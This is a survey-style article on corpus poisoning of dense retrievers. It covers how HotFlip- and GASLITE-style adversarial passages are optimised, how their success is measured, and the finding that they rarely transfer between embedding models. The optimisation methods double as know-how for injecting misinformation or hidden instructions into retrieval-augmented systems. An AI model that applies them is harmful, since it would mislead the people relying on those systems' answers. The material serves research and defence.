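# Transferability of adversarial retrieval passages across embedding models

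## Dense retrieval and the passages optimised to deceive it

A dense retriever is a search system that uses a neural network, called an embedding model or encoder, to turn queries and passages into vectors (long lists of numbers). It returns the passages whose vectors best match the query's. Anyone who can add text to the searched collection can try to exploit this with an adversarial passage, a text optimised to rank highly under an embedding model for chosen queries, whether or not it answers them. The attacker optimises the passage against one particular model, and the passage transfers if it also ranks highly under a different one. Transferability matters because an attacker often cannot inspect the model behind a search system, or even find out which one it is.

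### How a dense retriever ranks passages

Older search engines match words. BM25, the standard method of this kind, scores a passage by the query terms it contains and gives rare terms more weight, so it misses passages that answer a question in different words. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) gives the example of a user who asks for the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings when the useful passage has the word "villain". The paper's system, DPR, found a passage containing the answer among its first 20 results for 78.4% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, compared with 59.1% for BM25.

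DPR has two encoders, one for questions (E_Q) and one for passages (E_P). Both start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and both output a vector of 768 numbers. The operator encodes the whole collection in advance, some 21 million Wikipedia passages, and stores the vectors in an index. When a question arrives, only the question needs encoding. A top-k search then finds the k stored vectors that score highest against the question's vector, with k usually between 20 and 100.

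Encoding queries and passages separately makes retrieval fast, but it also leaves the ranking open to manipulation. The ranking can use only the passage's single vector, so an attacker who controls that vector controls the passage's rank. This design is still common. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes most embedding models as encoders that produce their vector in a single pass.

The score is usually either the dot product or the cosine similarity of the query and passage vectors. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Cosine similarity is the cosine alone. For a query vector (1, 0) and two passage vectors, (1, 0) and (3, 3), cosine similarity ranks the first passage higher, 1 to 0.71, because its vector points in the same direction as the query's. The dot product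 ranks the second higher, 3 to 1, because its vector is longer. The two scores are equal when the vectors have length one. The choice of score affects rankings even when no passage is adversarial. In *BEIR* (2021), a benchmark that collects retrieval tasks from many fields, a model with cosine similarity favoured short documents and one with the dot product favoured long ones, since longer texts received longer vectors.

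Encoders acquire their sense of relevance through contrastive training. Each training example pairs a query q with a relevant passage p⁺ and a number of irrelevant ones p⁻, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = −log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / ( e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻) ) ].

The loss is small when the relevant passage scores far above the others. DPR takes most of its irrelevant passages from the same training batch, using the passage that answers one question as a wrong answer to the other questions. This training shapes the vectors of texts that resemble the training data, but it gives no guarantee about arbitrary strings of word fragments, and adversarial passages exploit this gap.

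Dense retrievers have also become a common way to supply language models with documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) presents the system that gave retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) its name. In it, DPR fetches the top k documents, and a text generator uses them as additional input when writing its answer. Any false claim or hidden instruction in a top-k passage therefore reaches the generator too.

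### The models that recur

Besides DPR, experiments on transfer often use five models or model series, which differ in their pretrained base, training data and similarity score.

Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*, trained Contriever without labelled pairs, treating two random excerpts of the same document as a match. A single BERT encoder embeds both queries and passages, and the dot product of their embeddings is the score. A second version, Contriever-ms, was trained further on MS MARCO, Microsoft's large collection of search queries and passages. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, trained ANCE, which also scores by dot product, on harder negative examples. They used the model under training to search the entire collection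 and took the irrelevant passages it ranked highly as negatives. Their MS MARCO version starts from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT.

The other three use cosine similarity or the dot product of unit-length vectors, which is equivalent. In *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) filtered 1.3 billion text pairs from the web down to about 270 million, trained E5 on those, and then fine-tuned it on labelled data. *M3-Embedding* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced BGE-M3, which is built on the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa and covers more than 100 languages. The newest are the Qwen3 embedding models, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Qwen3 Embedding*. They derived the models from Alibaba's Qwen3 language models in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and published the weights.

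The largest Qwen3 model represents each text as a vector of 4,096 numbers, while DPR uses 768. Even two models with vectors of equal size don't share a coordinate system, so an attacker can reuse a passage's text against another model but not its vector.

### What the attacker maximises

Most later work on the subject starts from the attack that Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, devised. Earlier attacks on search had edited a passage to lift its rank for one query or a handful. Zhong and colleagues wanted passages that would surface for queries the attacker had never seen. Their attacker holds a sample Q of the queries that users send, can add a few passages to a collection of millions, and leaves the retriever itself alone. The task is to find the sequence of tokens (words or word fragments) a that maximises the mean similarity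 to the sample:

(1/|Q|) Σ E_Q(qᵢ) · E_P(a).

The passage vector E_P(a) appears in every term of this sum, and the dot product is linear, so one can take it outside:

[ (1/|Q|) Σ E_Q(qᵢ) ] · E_P(a).

The bracketed term is the average of the query vectors, so the attacker can replace thousands of separate targets with one fixed vector, computed once. The same step works for cosine similarity if each query vector is first scaled to length one. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) used this identity to target the average vector of each batch of queries, which cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware, with similar success.

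Mean similarity, however, is only a proxy for the attacker's goal of a place in the top k, which also depends on how well the honest passages score. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) starts from the probability of reaching the top k and arrives at the average-vector formula as an estimate that requires no knowledge of the collection. In the paper's experiments, higher values of the formula were associated with better visibility in the results.

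How good the proxy can be depends on the query scope, meaning whether the attacker builds a passage for one query, for queries on one concept, or for queries of every kind. For a single query, the average is the query's own vector, but for a mixed set it may not be close to any of the queries. If half the queries point in one direction and half at a right angle to it, the average lies 45 degrees from each group and its cosine with each is only about 0.71. A passage that answers one of the queries can easily have a higher cosine with that query.

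This is why Zhong and colleagues cluster the queries when they build more than one passage. They use k-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors into a chosen number of groups around their respective averages, and optimise one passage per group. Ben-Tov and Sharif show that finding the best possible set of passages is computationally intractable in general, but of the query-grouping methods they compared, k-means was generally the most effective for a given number of passages. The grouping relies on the attacked model's query vectors, so another encoder might well group the same queries differently.

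### HotFlip and its dependence on one model

Once the attacker knows the target vector, they still have the harder task of finding a text whose vector is close to it. Tokens cannot be adjusted gradually, only replaced. A typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so running the encoder on every possible replacement at every position would take far too long.

HotFlip is a shortcut that Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) developed to make text classifiers err by changing a few characters. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) extended the idea to tokens and averaged the calculation over many inputs. Zhong and colleagues applied it to retrieval.

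Inside the encoder, every token first becomes a vector of its own, which the model looks up in a table. The attacker picks a position in the passage and computes the gradient of the similarity score with respect to the token vector there. The gradient gives the direction in which a small shift of that vector would raise the score fastest. If e_old is the present token's vector, e_new a candidate's and g the gradient, the estimated change in score is

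(e_new − e_old) · g.

Since e_old is the same for all candidates, the attacker can rank them by e_new · g alone, and multiplying the whole table by g once gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The estimate is often wrong because it is a linear approximation and swapping a token is not a small change. The attacker therefore uses it only to shortlist candidates, runs each resulting passage through the encoder to get its true score, and keeps the best one if it improves on the current text. The attacker then moves to another position. Zhong and colleagues start from an ordinary passage in the collection and end with near-gibberish that tends to contain words related to the target queries.

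Every part of this loop depends on the source model, the embedding model against which the attacker optimises the passage. The loop uses that model's token table, runs the gradient back through all of its layers, and measures the final score under its weights alone. The search therefore cannot distinguish a replacement that exploits a quirk of those weights from one that makes the passage more relevant. Passages optimised this way rarely work on unrelated models.

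### How vulnerable the source models are

Zhong and colleagues tested the attack in the white-box setting, with full access to the weights of the model under attack. They measured the attack success rate at 20 (ASR@20), the share of test queries for which at least one adversarial passage is among the top 20 results. The table below gives the rates, in per cent, on Natural Questions, with a collection of about 2.7 million passages. The last column shows the figures Li and colleagues obtained when they reran the original code.

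| Model | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages | 50 passages, rerun by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 | 96.0 |
| DPR-nq (trained on Natural Questions) | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 7.0 |
| DPR-mul (trained on several datasets) | 0.0 | 10.6 | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 | 34.5 |

Fifty passages, about 0.002% of this collection, reached almost every query under Contriever but fewer than one in five under DPR-nq, although both models started from the same BERT network. With 500 passages, Zhong and colleagues reached more than 50% of queries on every model. When they began each passage with a fixed sentence of misinformation and optimised only the rest, ten passages still reached 59.6% of queries under Contriever.

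The rerun confirms the broad ordering but not every number. The largest gap is for a single passage against Contriever-ms, where Li and colleagues measured 48.4% instead of 0.5% and suspect a typing error in the original. More generally, the 2023 rates call for some caution because the search optimises a sequence of tokens, while a real attacker can only insert text. When a model retokenises that text, the result may differ from the optimised sequence. Ben-Tov and Sharif give this as the main reason the 2023 method did worse in their own tests, which required actual text.

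Ben-Tov and Sharif's stronger method, GASLITE, discards candidates that do not survive the round trip. They tested it on nine models using the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, and counted an attack as successful if an adversarial passage ranked in the top ten. Against a single known query, GASLITE's passage always ranked first on all nine models. For unseen queries about a single concept, ten passages were enough to succeed on more than half of the queries on six of the models. For queries of every kind, 100 passages succeeded on only 5% to 20% of queries on most models. Contriever was again far easier to attack than the other models, partly because it scores by dot product and adversarial passages can acquire unusually long vectors. Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that Contriever, which earlier attack studies often used, is a poor guide to other models.

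*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) applied HotFlip with clustered queries to newer retrievers built from large language models and again found that success rates varied substantially between models and datasets. The objective can also be optimised without gradients. In *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for optimising text, ten passages aimed at the average query vector achieved success rates of 72% to 76% on both E5 and text-embedding-3-small, a commercial OpenAI model whose weights are secret. The attack on the OpenAI model used random trial and error instead of gradients. It still required submitting text to the model and scoring every attempt on the vector that came back. An attacker who must finish the passage on one model and hope that it works on another has much less access to the target.

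## What it means for a passage to transfer, and how transfer is measured

Researchers use "transfer" for three results. A passage may work for queries the attacker never saw, in a collection the attacker did not build it for, or under an embedding model other than the source model. A passage can do very well on new queries and new collections and still fail under a new model.

### New queries, new collections, new models

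Zhong and colleagues kept their test queries out of the optimisation, so their success rates on Natural Questions measure transfer to unseen queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif made this test harder by keeping only the 30% of held-out queries that least resembled any query used in the attack. Success fell from 72% to 59% for queries about mortgages and from 64% to 57% for queries about iPhones. Li and colleagues used no queries in their attack and instead targeted the average vector of each group of genuine passages. Against Contriever, adversarial passages amounting to 0.01% of the collection still reached more than 80% of queries in both collections they tried.

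Zhong and colleagues also inserted the 50 passages they had built on Natural Questions into eight other collections and ran those collections' own queries, using Contriever as the retriever throughout. The table gives the success rates for the top 20 results, in per cent.

| Collection | Subject | All 50 passages | One passage, chosen by the nearest training query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia questions | 99.4 | 93.9 |
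| HotpotQA | Wikipedia questions | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| FEVER | fact checking | 97.9 | 63.9 |
| Quora | duplicate questions | 97.2 | 81.0 |
| MS MARCO | web search | 95.3 | 77.1 |
| FiQA | finance | 94.1 | 74.5 |
| TREC-COVID | biomedicine | 90.0 | 68.0 |
| SCIDOCS | scientific papers | 76.1 | 25.2 |
| ArguAna | arguments | 69.6 | 23.5 |

The last column tests whether the collections simply contain similar questions. For each test query, Zhong and colleagues found the most similar training query and inserted only the passage that scored highest for that training query. This restriction lowered the success rate by 5.5 percentage points on Natural Questions but by 51 on SCIDOCS. Many of the scientific queries must therefore have retrieved passages built for quite different questions.

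Zhong and colleagues' attack succeeded on 94.1% of financial questions in a collection it was not built for. When they changed the model instead, the success rate was below 0.5% between Contriever and its fine-tuned version, and zero between unrelated models. *Phantom* (2024), an attack on queries that contain a chosen trigger word, showed the same pattern. A passage built with MS MARCO reached the top five for Natural Questions queries every time, but passages built on Contriever never reached the top five under DPR or ANCE.

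The way Contriever embeds adversarial passages probably explains much of their success across collections. It gives them long vectors, which raise the dot product with almost any query whose vector points in roughly the same direction. When Zhong and colleagues capped the length of all passage vectors, success on Natural Questions fell from 99.4% to as little as 0.6% at moderate caps. Another model may not give the same text a long vector.

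Results on other encoders are mixed. Ben-Tov and Sharif's GASLITE passages also carried over to new collections, especially those with a narrow subject, such as FiQA and the science collection SciFact. In *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found almost no such transfer on GTR-base, an encoder from Google. Fifty passages built with their DIGA method on FiQA queries reached 14.3% of FiQA queries, 1.8% of those in SCIDOCS and 0.5% of those in Natural Questions.

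### How much access the attacker has

The idea of attacking a hidden model through a visible one comes from research on classifiers. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) defined transferability as the property that some inputs made to mislead one model also mislead others, even models of a very different design. They altered images of handwritten digits to fool one classifier and tested them on others. A support vector machine misclassified 91% of the images made to fool a logistic regression model, while a deep neural network misclassified at most 38% of the images made to fool any one model. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the share of adversarial examples that transfer ranges from a few per cent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data.

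These figures do not carry over to retrieval, because an attack on a digit classifier succeeds if it produces any of nine wrong answers, while an adversarial passage has to outscore nearly every genuine passage in the collection.

In direct transfer, the attacker optimises a passage on a source model and uses it against the target model without first querying the target. The attacker may pick the source model as a surrogate, a stand-in for the target they cannot inspect, but cannot check how good a stand-in it is. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of adversarial examples, says that an attacker who trains a model on their own data relies "somewhat on luck".

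An attacker who can send inputs to the target can do better by training the surrogate to imitate the target's outputs. Transfer improves as the copy becomes more accurate. Papernot and colleagues sent 800 queries each to Amazon's and Google's commercial classification services and trained a copy of each on the answers. Amazon's service then misclassified 96.19% of their adversarial inputs, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. Against a retriever, the attacker would collect vectors or rankings instead of class labels.

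The attacker can also optimise directly on the target model instead of a surrogate, submitting candidate texts and keeping those that score best. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, did this through the public interfaces of commercial embedding services, with up to 150,000 submissions per targeted query. On an OpenAI model, this cost about 21 US cents per targeted query. They report close to 100% retrieval on eight models, but they optimised each passage on the same model they tested it on, so these results don't measure transfer. They measured transfer separately by testing finished texts on other models, and those results varied widely.

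The label "black-box" covers all of these situations. DIGA is black-box because it needs no gradients, yet it scores every candidate using the attacked model's vectors. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) uses "surrogate transfer" for passages optimised on Contriever and then tested on other retrievers. This is direct transfer, since Contriever was not trained to imitate those retrievers.

### Four names for one measure

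Most studies of retrieval attacks report the success rate in the top k (ASR@k), but they use different names and values of k. Ben-Tov and Sharif call it appeared@k, and Qian calls it the hit rate, HR@k. Chang and colleagues report Recall@5. Recall normally means the share of relevant documents that a search finds, but they insert one malicious text per query and count only that text as relevant. Recall is therefore 0 or 1 for each query, and its average across queries equals ASR@5.

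Only the retrieval rate measures transfer between embedding models, but papers on retrieval-augmented generation often use "attack success rate" for a different quantity. In *InceptionRAG* (2026), it is the share of queries for which the system generates the attacker's chosen answer, so the retriever must find the passage and the language model must base its answer on it. For one attack on Natural Questions, Qian reports that the passage was in the top ten for 84.6% of queries, but that a GPT-4 judge found the generated answer endorsed the false claim for only 57.5%. The results also depend on how a successful answer is defined. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) found that changing the criterion altered the ranking of defences.

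A shared definition still does not make the numbers comparable, because the studies apply it to very different tasks.

| Study | Measure | Query scope | Adversarial passages | Collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | ASR@20 | every kind | usually 1 to 50 in total | 2.7 million passages or more for the main tests |
| Wang and colleagues (DIGA) | ASR@5, ASR@20 | every kind | usually 1 to 50 in total | from 3,600 to 2.7 million |
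| Ben-Tov and Sharif | appeared@10 | one query, one concept, every kind | 1, up to 10, up to 100 | mainly 8.8 million |
| Chang and colleagues | Recall@5 | one query | 1 per query | 11 collections, up to 8.8 million |
| Qian | HR@10 | one query | 1 per query | 361,000 and 8.8 million |

Query scope alone can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Under E5, the success rate of Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack fell from 100% for single known queries to 43% for queries about one concept with one passage (70% with ten), and to 9.5% for queries of every kind, even with 100 passages. A study that reports 60% transfer for single queries therefore does not show a stronger effect than one that reports 10% for queries of every kind.

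Attack success also depends on the collection. With 100 passages aimed at queries of every kind, the same attack on E5 succeeded on 45% of Natural Questions queries, compared with the 9.5% on MS MARCO. In Wang and colleagues' tests on GTR-base, 50 HotFlip passages reached 9.6% of queries on Natural Questions and 71.2% on NFCorpus, a medical collection. NFCorpus has only about 3,600 documents, so 50 passages make up more than 1% of it.

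Qian reran earlier attacks under one protocol and warns against substituting the new results for the originals. PoisonedRAG's reported success rate at producing the attacker's chosen answer was 97%, but it fell to 48.2% in Qian's rerun. The original test used five adversarial passages per question and checked whether the output contained the answer's wording, while Qian used one passage and a GPT-4 judge.

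### The threshold a passage has to clear

A success rate records only whether a passage entered the top k. Suppose an attacker optimises a passage for one query on model A and then tests it on model B. The cosine similarities below are invented.

| | Model A (source) | Model B (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Passage before optimisation | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Passage after optimisation | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 20th genuine result | 0.70 | 0.68 |
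| Outcome at k = 20 | success | failure |

Under model A, the passage scores higher than the 20th genuine result, so it enters the top 20. Under model B, its similarity to the query rises by 0.27, compared with 0.38 under A, but it still scores 0.06 below the 20th genuine result. About 70% of the gain transferred, yet ASR@20 is zero, the same as if the similarity under B had not risen at all. If the 20th genuine result under B had scored 0.60, the same passage would have counted as a complete success.

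Chang and colleagues call this threshold the corpus competition level. It is the similarity between a query and its K-th ranked genuine document, with K equal to 5 in their tests. On NFCorpus it averaged about 0.64, and their attack never failed. On MS MARCO it averaged 0.75 for the queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. Corpus size alone was a poor predictor of success. With the same attack and encoder, the success rate was 99.8% on FEVER, which has 5.4 million documents, and 77.5% on ArguAna, which has fewer than 9,000.

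Collection size matters when the extra documents compete for the same queries. To reach the top K results, an adversarial passage must beat the K-th highest score among the genuine documents, and adding genuine documents can raise that score but never lower it. In Qian's tests, the hit rate was 84.6% with 361,000 Wikipedia passages and 74.2% in a sampled evaluation built from 21 million.

Chang and colleagues measured competition for passages optimised on the target model, but a transferred passage has to exceed the same kind of threshold, usually by a smaller similarity margin. Transfer could therefore look absent on a collection with many good answers and substantial on one with few. To separate transfer from the effect of the collection, a study would have to report how far each passage's score is above or below that of the K-th highest-scoring genuine passage under the same model.

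Raw similarity can't replace retrieval rank as a measure of transfer, because different models' scores fall in different parts of the scale. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the similarity between unrelated text and their test queries averaged 0.69 under E5 and 0.02 under MiniLM, a small and popular encoder, though the text did not reach the top ten under either model.

Chang and colleagues also report two measures that reward a higher rank. Mean reciprocal rank gives a passage 1 for first place and 0.2 for fifth, while nDCG lowers the reward more gently. Both were cut off at five results, so they also give a passage in sixth place the same score as one in millionth place, which is zero. Raising k counts more of the passages that rank below a small cutoff. The 100 passages that reached the top ten for 9.5% of MS MARCO queries under E5 reached the top 100 for 56%.

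### Two controls

A passage's failure to transfer means little unless the passage worked on its source model. When Papernot and colleagues compared classifiers of the same type, they tuned the attack until the source model misclassified nearly all the altered images before testing those images on other models. For retrieval, Li and colleagues published a grid of source and target models, with success on the source model along the diagonal. Fifty passages built on Contriever reached about 99% of queries under Contriever itself, so their failure under other models is informative. Those built on DPR-nq reached only 7% or 12% of queries under DPR-nq itself, depending on the implementation, so a score of zero under another model shows little about transfer.

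The same problem affects comparisons between query scopes. Ben-Tov and Sharif observed weaker transfer for passages aimed at queries of every kind, but those passages also succeeded less often on the source model. On MiniLM, their success rate was below 1% even with 100 passages. Some of the apparent loss of transfer may therefore come from the weakness of the original attack.

To compare collections, Wang and colleagues divide the success rate of passages built for other collections by that of passages built for the target collection, then average the ratios. On Natural Questions, the passages DIGA built for that collection succeeded on 5.2% of queries, and those it built for other collections succeeded on 0.1% and 0.5%, which gives a transferability score of 5.8%. The score is only partly useful for comparing collections, because 0.1% of the 3,452 test queries is three or four queries,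 too few to support a precise ratio.

High success on the target can also mislead, because a text that is relevant to a query should rank highly under any competent encoder. To credit the optimisation, a study must therefore also test a relevant but unoptimised text. Ben-Tov and Sharif did this for single queries by pasting the query after the attacker's message, which involves no model. The message alone never reached the top ten, but with the query added it reached the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the model attacked.

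False statements written to answer a question can rank highly even without the question's wording. Chang and colleagues inserted such statements without optimising them, using Contriever as the retriever, and found them in the top five for 46% of queries on MS MARCO, 56% on Natural Questions and 100% on HotpotQA, where optimisation could not have improved retrieval success. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) counted the passages that succeed against several models at once, and found that many worked on both a retriever and a reranker, a model that reorders search results. The passages in that comparison contained the query or its keywords, so the overlap may arise because both models respond to matching words.

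This control matters for Qian's average hit rate of 64.7% on retrievers not used in the optimisation. Each of Qian's passages starts as the top genuine result for its query, and the optimisation is meant to keep it retrievable after a false claim is added. Much of the 64.7% could therefore come from the original passage's relevance. The right baseline is the hit rate of the same passages on the same retrievers, with the claim added but without the optimisation.

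Ordinary relevance is a much smaller concern when passages target a wide range of queries, because one text cannot be relevant to all of them. Ben-Tov and Sharif filled 100 passages with sample queries and tested them on unseen queries of every kind. On seven of nine models, none of the passages reached the top ten for any query.

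## Transfer between unrelated open models

Three studies moved HotFlip passages unchanged from one open model to another, and the passages almost never worked on the second model. All three studies used 50-token passages aimed at queries of every kind, searched collections of millions of texts, and measured success by whether a passage reached the top 20 results. But many of the passages barely worked on their own source model, so the results are weaker evidence against transfer than their agreement suggests.

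Many of the models descend from BERT, so two models count as unrelated here if neither was developed from the other and they are not versions of the same retriever. Contriever and DPR are therefore unrelated, although both started from BERT.

### Three studies, one outcome

Zhong and colleagues discuss transfer between models in a single paragraph. They found success rates below 0.5% between similar models, such as from Contriever to Contriever-ms, and no transfer between model families. They also tested 50 passages built on Contriever against BM25, a word-matching search method, on Natural Questions, and the passages succeeded on 0% of queries.

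The BM25 result is weak evidence about transfer. When Zhong and colleagues optimised the attack directly against BM25, the search filled each passage with one repeated word, and 50 such passages also succeeded on 0% of queries. If passages optimised against BM25 itself fail, passages optimised against another model are unlikely to do better.

Li and colleagues ran the first systematic test. They used the five dense retrievers from the 2023 study and added TAS-B, which learned partly by imitating other models' scores, and the more recent Dragon+. For each model, they built sets of 10 and 50 passages from the Natural Questions training queries, inserted them into that collection, and ran its 3,452 test queries on all seven models. They did this with both the original code and their own faster version, so the two set sizes and two versions give four grids of source and target models. The table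 shows the grid with the most transfer, from the faster version with 50 passages. Figures are success rates in per cent, and the diagonal shows success on the source model.

| Source ↓ / Target → | Contriever | Contriever-ms | DPR-nq | DPR-mul | ANCE | TAS-B | Dragon+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | **99.4** | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Contriever-ms | 8.9 | **95.4** | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
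| DPR-nq | 0.1 | 0.0 | **12.0** | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DPR-mul | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | **31.5** | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ANCE | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | **43.4** | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TAS-B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | **23.9** | 0.1 |
| Dragon+ | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | **19.2** |

The four grids contain 168 off-diagonal results, of which 144 are 0.0%. Only one pair exceeds 0.5%. Passages built on Contriever-ms succeeded on 0.8% to 8.9% of queries under Contriever, the model from which Contriever-ms was fine-tuned. The highest rate between unrelated models is 0.3%, or about ten queries, from ANCE to Contriever with the original code. The other non-zero rates between unrelated models are 0.1% or 0.2%.

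Rates this low are hard to distinguish from chance. Among 50 ordinary passages drawn at random from the 2.7 million in Natural Questions, one would be expected to appear in the top 20 for about 0.04% of queries, or one or two of the 3,452. A rate of 0.1% corresponds to between two and five queries. Ten of the 13 non-zero results between unrelated models have Contriever as the target, the easiest of the seven to attack, so there may be a small real effect there, but it would be of no use to an attacker. Li and colleagues report the same outcome on MS MARCO but do not print the grids.

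*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* ran the test on newer models. Its eight retrievers are BGE-M3, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model, Contriever-ms (labelled "Contriever"), and five more built on large language models. Linq and GTE are general-purpose retrievers, while ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed specialise in queries that require reasoning. The study built 50 passages on each model for each of three collections (Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA), repeated this with five random seeds, and tested the passages on the seven other models. All 168 results (56 ordered pairs of models on three collections) were below 1%. Some pairs are related, since ReasonEmbed builds on Qwen3.

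The study reports only this upper limit, not the individual rates. On Natural Questions, 1% is about 35 queries, so an effect three times as large as the one from ANCE to Contriever would not have been visible.

### Which of the failures are informative

The study does report how well the passages worked on their own source models. The table gives the mean success rates, in per cent, for 10 and 50 passages.

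| Source model | Natural Questions, 10 | Natural Questions, 50 | MS MARCO, 10 | MS MARCO, 50 | HotpotQA, 10 | HotpotQA, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-ms | 78.8 | 94.8 | 49.0 | 89.3 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 0.6 | 6.1 | 22.7 | 55.0 |
| Linq | 4.5 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 15.6 | 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | 5.4 | 11.9 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 8.7 | 24.1 |
| DIVER | 10.6 | 20.7 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 3.7 | 13.5 |
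| Qwen3 (8B) | 1.3 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 0.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Passages built on GTE never worked on GTE, so their failure on other models is not evidence about transfer. The same is true wherever success on the source model was below 1%, because a transfer rate below 1% is then compatible with no loss. With 50 passages, this applies to GTE on all three collections, to ReasonIR on MS MARCO and HotpotQA, and to Qwen3 and Linq on MS MARCO. Each of these seven cases covers seven target models, so 49 of the 168 results are excluded.

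Contriever-ms's passages succeeded on 89% to 99% of queries under Contriever-ms itself and on fewer than 1% under any other model, so at most about one ninetieth of their success transferred. For BGE-M3 and Linq on HotpotQA, the share that transferred is below 2% and 2.3%, respectively. The share could be far larger for models whose passages succeeded less often on the source model. ReasonIR's passages succeeded on 3.8% of Natural Questions queries under ReasonIR itself, so as much as a quarter of that success could have transferred while staying below 1% of queries. For Qwen3 on Natural Questions, the maximum is nearly a fifth.

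One reasonable, if arbitrary, line is a source success of 20%, above which the 1% limit means that less than a twentieth survived. Eight of the 24 combinations of source and collection pass it:

- Contriever-ms on all three collections
- BGE-M3 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA
- DIVER on Natural Questions
- Linq and ReasonEmbed on HotpotQA

That leaves 56 of the 168 results, of which 21 come from Contriever-ms alone.

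The 2025 grid gives firmer evidence because Li and colleagues report their rates to a tenth of a per cent. Dragon+ falls just short of the 20% threshold, but its passages clearly lost effectiveness, dropping from 19.2% on Dragon+ itself to 0.2% on Contriever and 0.0% on every other model. DPR-nq's rate on its own model, 12%, is still too low to show much about transfer.

Transfer can fail because the target model is resistant, as well as because the attack on the source model was weak. Direct optimisation against GTE achieved nothing, so other models' passages may have failed under GTE because this method barely works on it at all. Neither explanation accounts for the failures between models on which the direct attack worked. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded on 55.0% of queries under BGE-M3 and 99.5% under Contriever-ms, yet passages optimised against either model succeeded on fewer than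 1% under the other. In the 2025 grid, the attack succeeded on 43.4% of queries under ANCE and 99.4% under Contriever, but ANCE's passages succeeded on only 0.1% under Contriever.

The 0% on GTE may be due more to the search than to the model. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), a paper on defences, reports very low HotFlip success and attributes it to a small search budget of 30 candidates and 30 iterations. Stronger models, including GTE-large and multilingual E5, needed more iterations. GTE-large is a different model from the 7-billion-parameter GTE in the 2026 study, so this explanation may not apply there. However, Li and colleagues found that longer searches generally raised success on Contriever-ms. A more extensive search might produce passages that work on GTE, but the present results give no basis for predicting whether those passages would transfer.

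The evidence that adversarial passages transfer poorly between unrelated models is strong for passages built on either version of Contriever, and reasonably strong for those built on ANCE, DPR-mul, TAS-B, Dragon+ and BGE-M3. Among retrievers built on large language models, the evidence comes from Linq, DIVER and ReasonEmbed, mostly on one collection each. It is weak for Qwen3, and there is almost none for ReasonIR and GTE. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* concludes that direct transfer is largely ineffective against modern LLM-based retrievers. This holds for passages built on older encoders, but the study hardly tested passages built on the most resistant newer models.

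### A white-box figure that did not replicate

For a single passage on Natural Questions under Contriever-ms, Zhong and colleagues reported 0.5% in 2023. Li and colleagues reran the experiment and got a mean of 48.4% over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. They suspected a typing error and wrote to Zhong and colleagues, but had received no answer by publication.

A typing error could explain that one number, but the rerun came out higher in all six settings for this model.

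| Contriever-ms | 2023 result | Rerun of the original code (2025) | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 1 passage | 0.5 | 48.4 | – |
| Natural Questions, 10 passages | 52.5 | 84.0 | 78.8 |
| Natural Questions, 50 passages | 80.9 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| MS MARCO, 1 passage | 2.4 | 9.8 | – |
| MS MARCO, 10 passages | 20.9 | 60.9 | 49.0 |
| MS MARCO, 50 passages | 34.9 | 95.3 | 89.3 |

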